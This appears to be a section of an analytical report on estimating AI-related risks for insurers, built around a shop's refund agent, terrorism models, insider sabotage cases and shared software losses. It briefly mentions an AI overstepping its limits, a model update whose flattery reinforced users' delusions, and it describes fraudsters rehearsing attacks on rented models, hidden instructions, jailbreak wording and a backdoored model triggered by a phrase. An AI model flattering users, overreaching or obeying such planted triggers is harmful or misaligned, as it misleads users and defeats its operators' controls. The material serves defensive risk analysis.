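Rehearsal also weakens limits on attempts, such as blocking an account after ten requests. A fraudster can make 500 attempts on the rented model and send the shop only a message that worked there. If half of such messages also work on the shop's agent, his first request has a 50% chance of success.

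Published test results can save an attacker some work. For example, he could have learned from OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol that instructions hidden in a document were more likely to work than instructions typed into the chat. But withholding such figures also has a drawback, because customers need them to choose a product.

Brown and Cox suggest that defenders try to make attacks look less worthwhile to the attacker, as well as less likely to succeed. For the shop, this favors defenses a fraudster can't practice against. If a person reviews one in five refund requests, chosen at random, the fraudster can't find out by testing a rented model whether his will be reviewed. A low payment limit reduces his reward even if he knows about it.

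The shop's log won't reliably show whether fraudsters are practicing elsewhere. Of last year's 100 attempts, 90 failed, and some of those may have been fraudsters practicing on the shop itself. If they practice elsewhere, the log won't include their failures, so the shop may see fewer attempts and lose more money.

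## Using the record of past attacks

The shop's fraud log has gaps, but it records real attacks, and the company can use it to calculate a base rate of 100 attempts and 10 successes a year. That rate is useful even though fraudsters choose what to do. Nobody can predict when a particular couple will conceive, but a country's birth rate usually changes slowly because it averages over a huge number of separate decisions. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, use a similar comparison to suggest why terrorism might follow regular patterns worldwide even though every plot has local causes.

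Averaging works best when many attackers act separately. A shop that 100 different people each tried to cheat once last year can forecast next year's attempts fairly well. The forecast is much less reliable if one gang made all 100 attempts, because the gang may retire or hire more people.

Terrorism is a hard test for this approach because large attacks are rare and organized groups carry out many of them. But insurers have used models to price terrorism risk since soon after September 11, 2001.

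### From plots to attacks

RMS, a firm that models catastrophes for insurers, developed its terrorism model in 2002. It explains the method in *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, a white paper written while Congress was debating whether to renew the government backstop for terrorism insurance.

RMS starts by counting plots that led to convictions, which are public even though terrorists keep their plans secret. There were 30 such major US plots in the decade after September 11. RMS also counts the few plots that the authorities missed.

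It then estimates how likely the authorities are to stop a plot. That likelihood rises with the number of plotters, since each has friends and relatives who might talk. If, for illustration, each plotter has a 20% chance of giving the plot away, a lone attacker escapes notice 80% of the time, a group of ten about 11%, and a group of 19, the number of hijackers on September 11, about 1%.

Next, the model divides the attacks among weapons and targets. RMS assumes that terrorists choose weapons that are easy to get and targets where they can do a lot of damage despite the security. As a result, more than 75% of the expected US loss falls in five urban areas, with 41% in New York. Finally, a computer simulates the damage from more than 90,000 possible attacks, ranging from car bombs to nuclear explosions.

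In *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (2005), Gordon Woo, a risk expert at RMS, gives an example of attackers taking the path of least resistance. The United States strengthened or moved its embassies after the 1998 bombings in Kenya and Tanzania. In 2003, terrorists scouted a relocated US diplomatic mission in Turkey but instead bombed the British consulate in Istanbul and the local headquarters of the bank HSBC.

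Foiled plots are useful to a modeler because completed attacks are rare. Before the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, RMS counted only three major plotters in the United States whom the authorities had failed to stop. They had hidden bombs in a shoe, in underpants and in a car in Times Square, and none of the bombs worked. An analyst who counted only successful attacks would have had no data from that list, whereas 30 plots in ten years are enough to estimate a rate of about three a year.

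But convictions also depend on how hard the police look. Mueller and Stewart's *Terrorism and Bathtubs* examines 124 plots by Islamist extremists in the United States from September 11 through 2017. The authorities stopped 97 of them, and Mueller and Stewart consider most of those plotters naive and inept, especially when they had no help from FBI infiltrators. If that is right, a count of convictions overstates how many plots would have become attacks.

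### When one attack affects the next

Statisticians often model accidents as a Poisson process, in which events happen at a constant average rate and one event doesn't change the chance of another. If major attacks followed this pattern at a rate of one a year, three or more would happen in about 8% of years.

Woo thinks the real chance of three separate major attacks in a year is far smaller, because governments tighten security after the first. Governments can't prevent hurricanes, and four hit Florida in 2004. RMS therefore calls terrorism a "control process," meaning that the authorities push the rate of attacks back down when it rises. Woo accepts that minor attacks, such as individual shootings and kidnappings, may happen more or less at random.

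Other evidence suggests that attacks cluster. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, notes that terrorist attacks are correlated over weeks and months, partly because one attack can make another more likely. This is consistent with Woo, who was writing about spectacular attacks that provoke a national response.

Fraud against the refund agent probably resembles Mohler's clusters more than Woo's spectacular attacks. A trick that works attracts imitators until the shop notices and blocks it, so very quiet years and very bad years are both more likely than under a Poisson process.

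### Three models of the same risk

Mitchell and Silke (2023), in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models*, compared RMS's model with its two main rivals, Sunstone and Touchstone. All three combine past attacks with expert opinion, but they cover very different things:

| | Sunstone | RMS | Touchstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it estimates probabilities | Worldwide, with some gaps | Major cities in seven countries | United States |
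| Possible targets | About 1.3 million | About 7,000 | About 300,000 |
| Smallest bomb | Under 25 kg | 272 kg | 226 kg |
| Shootings | Yes | No | No |
| Basis for attack rates | Past attacks, weighted by age and adjusted by experts | Past attacks, their difficulty and how often authorities foil them | Panels of security experts, with historical data |

RMS and Touchstone leave out small attacks because they are unlikely to cause catastrophic property losses. That is reasonable for an insurer worried about a truck bomb in Manhattan, but it excludes the shootings and truck rammings that have been common in the West in recent years. Sunstone includes them but calculates damage crudely, ignoring a building's height and construction.

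The models also share a weakness in their data. Incident databases mostly contain attacks that succeeded to some degree, and people without access to secret intelligence can't tell how many plots each country foiled. A country with few attacks may have few terrorists or very good police. Touchstone makes some allowance for foiled attacks, but Sunstone has no numerical adjustment for them.

Mitchell and Silke found little academic work on how well any of the models perform, and they left a comparison of all three on the same set of buildings to later research. They say the models can produce very different prices for the same insurance. They call Sunstone's approach to probabilities "simplistic and somewhat arbitrary," even though Mitchell works for Guy Carpenter, the company that owns Sunstone.

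### How surprising was September 11?

Counting past attacks shows how often they happen, but an insurer also needs to know how bad one could be. Clauset and Woodard asked how likely an attack as large as September 11 was, given the record of other attacks. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people by the database's count, so that it couldn't influence the answer. The largest remaining attack was a truck bombing in Iraq that killed about 500.

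They then fitted curves to the larger attacks that remained, mostly those with at least ten deaths. One curve was a power law, in which the number of attacks that kill at least *x* people shrinks in proportion to a power of *x*:

number of attacks with at least *x* deaths ∝ *x*^−1.4

Under this curve, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 1/25 as common as those that kill at least 10, and attacks that kill at least 2,749 are about 1/2,600 as common. The database has 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths, so the expected number at least as deadly as September 11 is 994/2,600, or 0.38. The chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^−0.38, or about 32%. Clauset and Woodard's fuller calculation, which allows for uncertainty about the exponent, gives 30%.

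Other curves fitted the data about as well but gave different estimates: 11% for a log-normal curve, 19% for a stretched exponential, and 35% for a power law with a flexible starting point. Across all four estimates, the 90% confidence intervals run from 6% to 67%. Clauset and Woodard concluded that September 11 was not a statistical fluke. But an insurer would still find it hard to set a price from this range, because it could justify prices that differ by a factor of ten.

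Their forecasts for 2012–2021 varied even more. The chance of another attack as large as September 11 was 4–12% if the world had 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with about 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000. Mohler points out that most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how many attacks there will be, rather than from the choice of curve.

The choice of curve can also change the estimate a great deal. For attacks with explosives, Clauset and Woodard put the historical probability of one as large as September 11 at 37%. Mohler fitted a separate curve to the 43 deadliest bombings and got about 4%, though he acknowledged that 43 events may be too few to settle the question.

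All of these estimates also reflect past security measures. Clauset and Woodard could analyze only the attacks that got through, so their results apply to a world with roughly the same policing.

### Bathtubs and averages

Mueller and Stewart think that fear leads people to exaggerate the danger of terrorism. From 1970 to 2016, terrorists killed an average of 74 people a year in the United States, which made the annual risk about 1 in 4 million. The risk of drowning in a bathtub was about 1 in 725,000. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014), Mueller and Stewart add that regulators generally treat annual risks of death below about 1 in a million as acceptable. They accuse officials of keeping security measures that aren't worth their cost out of fear of the public's reaction.

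Fear has also produced some bad forecasts. In 2004, Graham Allison of Harvard judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America was more likely than not within a decade. In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year, which implies a 91% chance over eleven years. Neither happened. Mueller and Stewart argue that anyone who expects terrorists to become far more destructive than their record suggests should have to show why.

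The law professor Kenneth Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, sides with the journalist Justin Fox, who calls it incompetent to compare deaths from terrorism with deaths in bathtubs. Bathtub deaths occur in many small, unrelated events, so their total hardly changes from year to year. Terrorism has a heavy tail, meaning that a few huge events account for much of the harm, and Fox argues that even 50 years of data may not be enough to predict the next year. The risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff told Fox that people "who just look at the average are doing the analysis wrong."

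Mueller and Stewart's own figures support this objection. Of the 3,463 deaths counted in their US average, 2,982 occurred in 2001. Without that year, the average falls from 74 deaths a year to about 10. An analyst working from the record in 2000 could not have predicted the higher average.

In a heavy-tailed record, the average is usually too low because most records are too short to contain the worst events. Suppose the shop loses $10,000 to fraud in an ordinary year and also has a 1% chance each year of losing $5 million. Its true average loss is $60,000 a year. But a ten-year record has a 90% chance of containing no large loss, and its average would then be $10,000 a year. With one large loss, the average would be $510,000. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) found a similar problem in records of war deaths. When the analysis included smaller wars,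 the estimated true average was up to almost three times the recorded average.

Mueller and Stewart reply that uneven numbers don't prevent sensible analysis, since deaths from tornadoes can also vary twentyfold from year to year. That is true, but attackers, unlike tornadoes, can seek out poorly protected targets. They make a stronger point when they ask for evidence that attackers are becoming more capable. The possibility of a huge attack is a reason to estimate the probability of extreme attacks separately, but it doesn't justify basing that estimate on fear.

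### When a good rate goes out of date

An attack rate can also be wrong because attackers have changed what they do. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, made cyber insurers' estimates from past attacks wrong in this way. In US insurers' regulatory filings, the loss ratio for cyber policies (claims divided by premiums) rose from about 45% in 2019 to about 67% in 2020, and it stayed near that level in 2021. Premiums also rose in 2020, so total claims grew by more than half that year.

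Prices based on the quieter years were therefore too low. Insurers responded by charging much more and demanding better security, such as a second login step, and the ratio fell in 2022. An insurer that then relied on the 2020–21 average would have set its prices too high.

Something similar may have happened in fall 2026. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that lets AI agents find and exploit weaknesses. The weaknesses were not new, but the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. An attack rate measured in the spring would probably have been too low by November.

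The NCSC's report describes attacks that use AI as a tool, so it doesn't measure how often people attack AI systems. It still matters to the refund company, because an agent that can test every entry point on a corporate network can also send a chatbot thousands of differently worded complaints about a kettle.

### Two a year, then eight

Suppose another company suffers two successful attacks a year for three years, and then eight in the fourth. Its four-year average is 3.5 attacks a year. If the fifth year is like the fourth, a budget based on that average will cover fewer than half of the attacks.

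The jump probably isn't bad luck. If attacks were independent and came at a steady rate of two a year, a year with eight or more would occur about once in 900 years. The company should first check whether the eight attacks were separate. If one gang carried out six of them and the police have since arrested its members, there may be far fewer attacks next year.

A common compromise is to give recent years more weight. The company could halve the weight with each earlier year, so that the weights, starting from the latest year, are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. This gives an estimate of 5.2 attacks a year.

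Extra weight on recent data makes the estimate noisier, because it rests on fewer attacks. The last column below shows how far off each method would typically be if attacks were independent and the true rate had been a steady 4 a year all along:

| Method | Estimate from 2, 2, 2 and 8 attacks | Typical error at a steady rate of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Weights that halve each year | 5.2 | 1.2 |
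| Latest year only | 8.0 | 2.0 |

Using only the latest year's count picks up a real change fastest, but it doubles the typical error when the rate hasn't changed. A single year's count of eight is compatible with a true rate of about 3.5 to 16 a year. The best weight for recent data depends on how often the rate changes. A company whose attackers change their methods every few months should give recent data more weight, despite the added noise, than one that has faced the same petty fraud for a decade.

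Sunstone uses both approaches. To work out which kinds of attack hit which kinds of target, it gives each attack a weight of 0.65 if it happened in the last five years, 0.25 if it is five to ten years old, 0.08 if it is ten to 25 years old, and 0.02 if it is older. The total for each region depends on the number of attacks in the latest year, and experts can then raise or lower individual figures by up to 20%. Mitchell and Silke call the weights and the experts' review key weaknesses because both rest on judgment.

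If the company copied this method, the weights would not reflect its jump, because all 14 attacks happened within five years and would count equally. The total would reflect the jump immediately. It would be about 8, or between 6.4 and 9.6 after the experts' adjustment.

### Signs that come before the losses

A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before losses do. Failed attempts are a good candidate because they outnumber successful ones. The refund agent normally sees about 25 attempts a quarter, of which two or three succeed. If the number of attempts doubles, the company will see about 50, which is very unlikely to happen by chance if attempts are independent. Successes will rise to about five, but an ordinary quarter has five or more about 11% of the time. The company could therefore detect the change within one quarter by counting failed attempts, but might need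 several quarters to detect it by counting successes.

Indicators from outside the company can help too. On November 3, the NCSC's chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, three weeks before the agency reported the rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials pointed to a surge in the number of software flaws vendors were finding, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC's later report dated the increase in attacks to September, so a company that waited for official attack counts would have been about two months late.

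One good warning doesn't prove the indicator is reliable. A surge in discovered flaws can also mean defenders are fixing them faster, which should eventually make attacks harder. Before relying on an indicator, the company should check how often it rose in the past without an increase in losses, and keep a record of false alarms.

The number of failed attempts can also fall for bad reasons. Martin reports that current AI attack tools are easy to detect, but that the NCSC warns future ones may be stealthier. Fraudsters may also have started practising on a rented model, where the company can't see their failures. If attempts against the refund agent drop from 50 a quarter to 10, the company should investigate a random sample of the refunds it paid before concluding that the fraudsters have gone away.

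## Estimating harm by insiders

The refund company's fraud log records what customers send to the agent. The company's engineers don't appear in the log, because they can rewrite the agent's rules and don't need to trick it.

Suppose the engineers make 10,000 changes a year to the agent's rules and software. A colleague reviews each change, then automated tests check it. Each safeguard misses one harmful change in 1,000. If the two fail independently, they both miss one harmful change in a million. Even if all 10,000 changes were harmful, only 0.01 a year would get through on average, or one in a century.

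Now suppose the lead engineer can approve her own changes and edit the tests. Assume a 2% chance that she tries to plant a harmful change in a given year, and a 90% chance that she succeeds if she tries. That adds 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 a year, almost twice the figure for mistakes. If, more realistically, only one change in 100 is harmful, mistakes contribute 0.0001 a year and the insider accounts for 99% of the total.

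The first calculation goes wrong where it multiplies the two miss rates. The correct formula is

chance that both miss = chance that review misses × chance that the tests miss what review missed

The last term is 1 in 1,000 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when one person has disabled both safeguards. For honest mistakes, it can fall in between. If the reviewer also wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding may affect both the tests and the review, and the term might be 1 in 100.

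The table shows how the result changes with each assumption, keeping the worst case in which every change is harmful:

| Assumption changed | Mistakes per year | Insider per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| Each safeguard misses 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 0.0181 |
| Twice as many changes | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| 0.2% chance that the insider tries | 0.01 | 0.0018 | 0.0118 |
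| 10% chance that the insider tries | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 10% success rate | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Making both safeguards ten times better removes 99% of the mistakes but only about a third of the total. The chance that the insider tries matters much more, and the company has very little evidence about it. Six years without a known attempt are compatible with an annual chance of up to 39%, and the company may not know about every attempt.

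### The cockpit door

On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. Within half a minute of the door closing, the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He kept the door locked while people outside called, knocked and finally struck it violently. About ten minutes after the descent began, the plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

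*Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (BEA, 2016), the final report by France's air accident investigators, concludes that the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, crashed the plane deliberately. Airlines had installed reinforced cockpit doors after September 11, 2001, on the assumption that the threat would come from outside the cockpit. The door worked as designed, but it protected the co-pilot by keeping the captain out.

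Medical standards for pilots relied on a similar assumption. Under the "1% rule," regulators accept a small risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, for example by a heart attack, because a second pilot can take over. The second pilot can't take over if the first has locked them out. BEA reasoned that the acceptable risk of missing a mental disorder that could lead to a deliberate crash should be at least 100 times lower, at 0.01%. It acknowledged that this target may be hard to reach.

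Pilots also had to report their own loss of fitness between yearly medical examinations, so this safeguard depended on the co-pilot it was supposed to stop. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for him, but neither he nor his doctors told his employer.

BEA found 12 earlier events, dating back to 1980, in which a crew member had crashed a plane deliberately, might have done so, or had endangered a flight because of a mental disorder. In one of them, in November 2013, the autopilot of a Mozambican airliner was set to descend to the ground while the captain was alone in the cockpit. The cockpit recorder picked up repeated knocking before the crash, which killed 33 people. An analyst using an accident rate that leaves out hostile acts, as Boeing's does, could easily have overlooked this risk.

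After the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended keeping at least two people in the cockpit at all times. BEA thought this would make a deliberate crash harder but not impossible. In crashes in Japan in 1982 and Morocco in 1994, the other pilot was in the cockpit and couldn't prevent the crash. BEA said a door can't address a risk that could come from both sides, and it didn't recommend redesigning the door because it considered attacks from outside the greater danger.

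The refund company faces the same trade-off. If it lets only the lead engineer change the agent's rules, outsiders have fewer accounts to break into, but she has more power to do harm.

### Defending against a threat without a probability

For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a team of 60 people worked for three years and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study didn't fully cover sabotage, because the team found no convincing way to estimate how likely it was. The team did believe that saboteurs would find it difficult to cause an accident with large public consequences.

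The study estimated that with 100 reactors operating, an accident that killed at least 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor strike that did the same. That estimate left out deliberate harm. If insiders at each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of deliberately causing a core melt, the total chance of a core melt would be twice the published figure. Nobody could have confirmed or ruled out an insider risk that small from experience.

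The team knew that safeguards might not fail independently, so it looked for common mode failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. It called these failures the most uncertain area of the study. An insider can cause such a failure on purpose and choose which safeguards to disable.

Regulators dealt with sabotage by describing the attackers a nuclear plant must be able to defeat, a description they call the design basis threat. The current version, in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the Code of Federal Regulations, includes trained attackers who are willing to die, with help from an insider who may disable alarms or join the violence. It also lists "an internal threat" separately, but gives no probabilities. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, plants must defend against the specified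 attackers "with high assurance," and the agency regularly reviews the description.

The refund company could similarly pay a trusted tester to play an engineer who has full access to the agent's rules, knows how both safeguards work and has a month to prepare. The test would help the company estimate the success rate of an attack, but not how likely a real engineer is to try one, so it would still need a range for that. If the chance of trying is between 0.5% and 5% a year and the success rate is 90%, the company should expect between 0.0045 and 0.045 successful attacks a year.

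This approach can also be falsely reassuring, because a company can pass its own test by specifying a lazy or ignorant insider. An insurer should therefore ask who wrote the specification.

### Insider cases at AI companies

Few cases of insiders tampering with AI systems are public, and most of the details come from the companies involved.

In October 2024, after rumors spread on Chinese social media, TikTok's owner ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Some online accounts claimed that the incident had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars, according to the news site TechNode (2024). Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, reports that the company called online accounts of the damage exaggerated. ByteDance also said that its commercial projects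 and online operations were unaffected.

The company then sued the former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). It alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, as TechNode reported in November. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that it is unusual in China to sue an intern, and to seek such a large sum. The lawsuit is public record, but the claims about the tampering, the motive and the limited damage all come from ByteDance. An estimator could use the $1.1 million as a rough figure for severity, with the caveat that ByteDance chose the amount as the plaintiff.

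In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The behavior is well established because anyone on X could see those replies. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorization and had bypassed its review process, but it did not name the person or give a motive. If that account is right, one person could get around the safeguard, as in the example of the lead engineer. xAI promised additional checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review.

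In a more recent case, the US Department of Justice announced in October that prosecutors had charged an OpenAI employee with secretly trying to record conversations (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint alleges that the recording device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). It doesn't explain what the employee wanted to do with any recordings.

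Other details come only from OpenAI, which said that the employee had planned to plant more devices and that the company had no indication of improper access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data. The charge is an allegation, and it concerns eavesdropping rather than tampering with a model, so the case doesn't belong in a count of AI failures, but it is relevant to how often employees misuse their access. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers think AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

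These cases show that insiders at AI companies could realistically cause harm. They can't provide a rate, because nobody knows how many employees had similar access or how many incidents companies did not disclose.

### Malice, carelessness and bad decisions

Suppose the refund agent's $500 payment limit disappears and the shop loses $40,000. The lead engineer may have removed the limit so that her cousin could collect large refunds. She may have deleted it by mistake while rushing to fix something else, then skipped the tests. Or a manager may have approved the change to clear a Christmas backlog, after weighing the risk and misjudging it.

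Only the first is an insider attack. The second is an accident, even though she broke the rules, and the number of such accidents should rise with the number of rushed changes. The third is an authorized decision that turned out badly. Better review and testing might not have prevented it, because the change did exactly what the manager wanted. The company should record such losses separately, or its estimate of employee dishonesty will rise whenever management makes a poor decision. (If the agent removed the limit by itself, without anyone wanting it to, that would be overreach.)

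To tell the three cases apart, an investigator needs to know who approved the change, what they knew and who gained from it. Companies may also have reasons to prefer one label over another. Calling a change "unauthorized" shifts the blame for a bad decision to an employee, and calling it an "error" lets a company avoid admitting that it hired a saboteur. Without more evidence, an outside estimator should treat the motive in the Grok case as unknown.

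### What insurance against employee theft can offer

Fidelity insurance, also known as employee-crime insurance, has compensated employers for theft by their employees since the 19th century. Insurers can calculate a yearly claim rate by dividing the year's claims by the number of insured employees, but no one has a comparable rate for sabotage of AI systems.

Underwriters can't tell which bookkeeper will steal, so they estimate how much any bookkeeper could steal before someone noticed. They ask whether the person who signs checks also reconciles the bank account, whether large payments need two signatures, and how often an independent auditor checks the books. For the refund agent, an underwriter could ask whether the person who changes its rules can also edit its tests and logs.

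The claims record fits some AI cases much better than others. Redirecting refunds to a cousin is ordinary theft by a new method. But an intern who disrupts model training out of resentment may steal nothing, so a standard employee-theft policy probably wouldn't cover the loss and the claims record wouldn't include it.

Recent claim rates understate insider theft when thefts take years to discover and the number of employees with access is growing. Suppose 1,000 employees of insured companies can change an AI agent's rules this year, 2,000 next year and 4,000 the year after. Each year 1% of them start stealing, and employers take two years to find out. In the third year, employers discover the 10 thefts that began in the first. An insurer that divides those 10 thefts by the current 4,000 employees gets 0.25%, a quarter of the true rate.

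Quiet dismissals lower the count further. An employer may fire a thief without making a claim, either to avoid embarrassment or because the loss is smaller than the deductible. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August but commented publicly only in October, after rumors had spread. If employers report one theft in three, the insurer's rate falls to about 0.08%, or one-twelfth of the true rate.

The average claim, by contrast, is probably larger than the average theft. Employers have more reason to report a large theft than a small one, and a thief who goes unnoticed for longer usually takes more. An estimator who corrects the frequency upward but keeps the average claim may therefore overstate the total loss.

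### Measures that change the estimate

The strongest measure is to split authority so that nobody controls both safeguards. Suppose the lead engineer can still edit the tests, but a colleague must approve her changes. The reviewer's miss rate of 1 in 1,000 comes from honest mistakes, whereas an insider can disguise a harmful change or submit it on a Friday afternoon, when the reviewer may rush. Using that rate to estimate successful attacks, which gives 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 a year, would therefore probably understate the risk.

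Suppose a disguised change gets past the reviewer 20% of the time. Suppose also that 5% of insiders who try can recruit the reviewer, which restores their 90% success rate. The expected number of successful attacks is then

0.02 × (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.0047 a year

That is about a quarter of the original 0.018, a large improvement, but it is still 235 times the tempting answer.

Logs that the insider can't alter mainly reduce severity. If a planted rule leaks $2,000 a day and the company finds it after 90 days, the loss is $180,000. If someone other than the insider checks a protected log twice a week, the loss might be $6,000.

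A log can prevent harm only if someone reads it in time. On the flight to Barcelona earlier on the day of the crash, the Germanwings co-pilot selected an altitude of 100 feet several times while alone in the cockpit. BEA says this may have been a rehearsal. The flight recorder stored those selections, but investigators read them only after the crash.

Limits on what one person can change are more useful against fast or irreversible harm. The company could apply every new rule to only 1% of requests for the first week, or cap the agent's total payments per day. Someone other than the lead engineer has to control the cap, or she could raise it before causing harm. These limits also reduce the damage an outsider could do with her stolen password.

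If a second person took ten minutes to approve each change, 10,000 changes a year would take almost 1,700 hours, close to a full-time job. If only 200 of those changes affect payments, permissions, tests or logs, the company could require the second approval for those alone, which would take about 33 hours a year. Someone other than the lead engineer should decide which changes need it.

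## Shared losses and the policy terms written for them

If the refund company's lead engineer sabotages its agent, one shop loses money, but if somebody sabotages the AI model that the agent runs on, thousands of companies could lose money on the same day. A shared loss is one event that harms many organizations at once, and insurers call their exposure to such events accumulation risk. An insurer that covers a thousand shops against unrelated frauds can expect only a few large claims a year, so it needs only a fairly small reserve. That reserve would cover only a small part of the losses if all thousand shops claimed at once.

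The best evidence about shared losses comes from ordinary software, where an attack and an accident have each spread through a routine update.

### Two bad updates

On June 27, 2017, Russian military hackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular in Ukraine, to release the malicious software now known as NotPetya. It copied itself from computer to computer and scrambled their disks. It displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no way to unscramble the data, even for victims who paid. It soon reached companies outside Ukraine, including the US drugmaker Merck and even some in Russia.

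On July 19, 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its protective software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

The White House put the total cost of NotPetya at about $10 billion, and Property Claim Services, which compiles insurers' losses, put insured losses at more than $3 billion. For the CrowdStrike accident, the cloud-risk firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses from the accident at $400 million to $1.5 billion worldwide.

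| | NotPetya, 2017 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Attack | Accident |
| Reach | More than 60 countries; over 40,000 computers at Merck alone | About 8.5 million computers |
| Recovery | Ten days to rebuild the shipping company Maersk's network; months of disruption at Merck | About 97% of computers back within a week |
| Total loss | About $10 billion | $5.4 billion at large US companies alone |
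| Insured loss | More than $3 billion | $0.4–1.5 billion |

Merck and Delta Air Lines can be roughly compared because each lost the use of about 40,000 computers. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at about $500 million. Merck claimed $1.4 billion. Its production suffered for months, and it had to borrow vaccine doses from a US government stockpile. Part of the gap comes from the companies being in different businesses, and CrowdStrike blamed Delta's own systems for the airline's slow recovery. But CrowdStrike could also tell customers exactly which file to delete, whereas Merck had to replace or rebuild its machines.

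An accident like CrowdStrike's is useful evidence about how far an attack could spread. It suggests that an attacker who took over the same update system could disable millions of computers in little more than an hour. He might reach even more by choosing a better time or by stopping the company from withdrawing the update. But the accident is no evidence of how likely anyone is to try, because the share of CrowdStrike's updates that were faulty measures only how often the company makes mistakes.

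The accident is also a poor guide to how long an attack would last. A simple formula separates the parts:

loss = daily cost of disruption × days of disruption + cost of repair

Suppose the refund agent stops working and the shop pays temporary staff $3,000 a day to handle refunds. If a faulty update caused the outage and the provider fixes it within a day, the shop loses $3,000. A saboteur who deletes the agent's rules and their backups might disable it for ten days and force the shop to spend $50,000 on rebuilding it, for a total loss of $80,000. The shop can learn the daily cost from past accidents, but to estimate the length of the outage and the cost of rebuilding, it has to ask what someone who wanted lasting damage would destroy.

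Recovery can depend partly on luck. Maersk recovered a vital copy of its network directory from an office machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before NotPetya could reach it.

Insured losses are a bad substitute for total losses. WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware attack seven weeks before NotPetya, cost about $4 billion, of which insurers bore about $60 million, or 1.5%, according to figures in the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers bore roughly 30% of NotPetya's cost. An analyst with only the insurers' figures would have thought NotPetya cost 50 times as much as WannaCry, when it cost about two and a half times as much.

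### One model behind many companies

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Elsewhere they describe the 80% as a share of the market in which businesses pay for access to models, which is a slightly different measure. The lead author also works for a company in the AI insurance business. But even if the true figure is somewhat lower, a flaw at one provider could affect a great many customers. If the three companies split 80% of deployments equally, each would provide the models for about 27%.

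Model variety and backups limit the damage. Each provider runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider ready. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, so the backup may share a data center with the model it is supposed to replace.

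A backup also helps only if somebody notices that they need it, as they would if a computer crashed. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model so flattering that it reinforced some users' delusions. OpenAI took about a week to withdraw the update. Because the model kept answering questions, no outage prompted customers to switch to a backup. An attacker who tampered with a model would have good reason to keep it working. For instance, the model might approve any refund request that contained a particular phrase and otherwise behave normally. The week OpenAI took to reverse a publicly visible accident would then be far too short an estimate of how long the tampering would last.

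Some weaknesses affect more than one provider. Researchers have demonstrated wording that gets past the safeguards of many models, and hostile instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. Switching providers wouldn't necessarily stop either attack. As of July, Trout and colleagues knew of no attack of this kind that had persisted or caused a major loss. They point out that companies rebuild much of their AI software every few months, which gives a hidden flaw less time to spread than it would have in older software such as an accounting program.

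### Intent and insurance

The cause of a shared loss affects who pays for it as well as how much damage it does. A policyholder generally can't insure harm that it intends, but it can insure against other people's attacks. If the shop's owners tell the agent to reject valid refund requests, they can't expect an insurer to pay the customers they cheated, but they can claim under a suitable policy if a fraudster tricks the agent.

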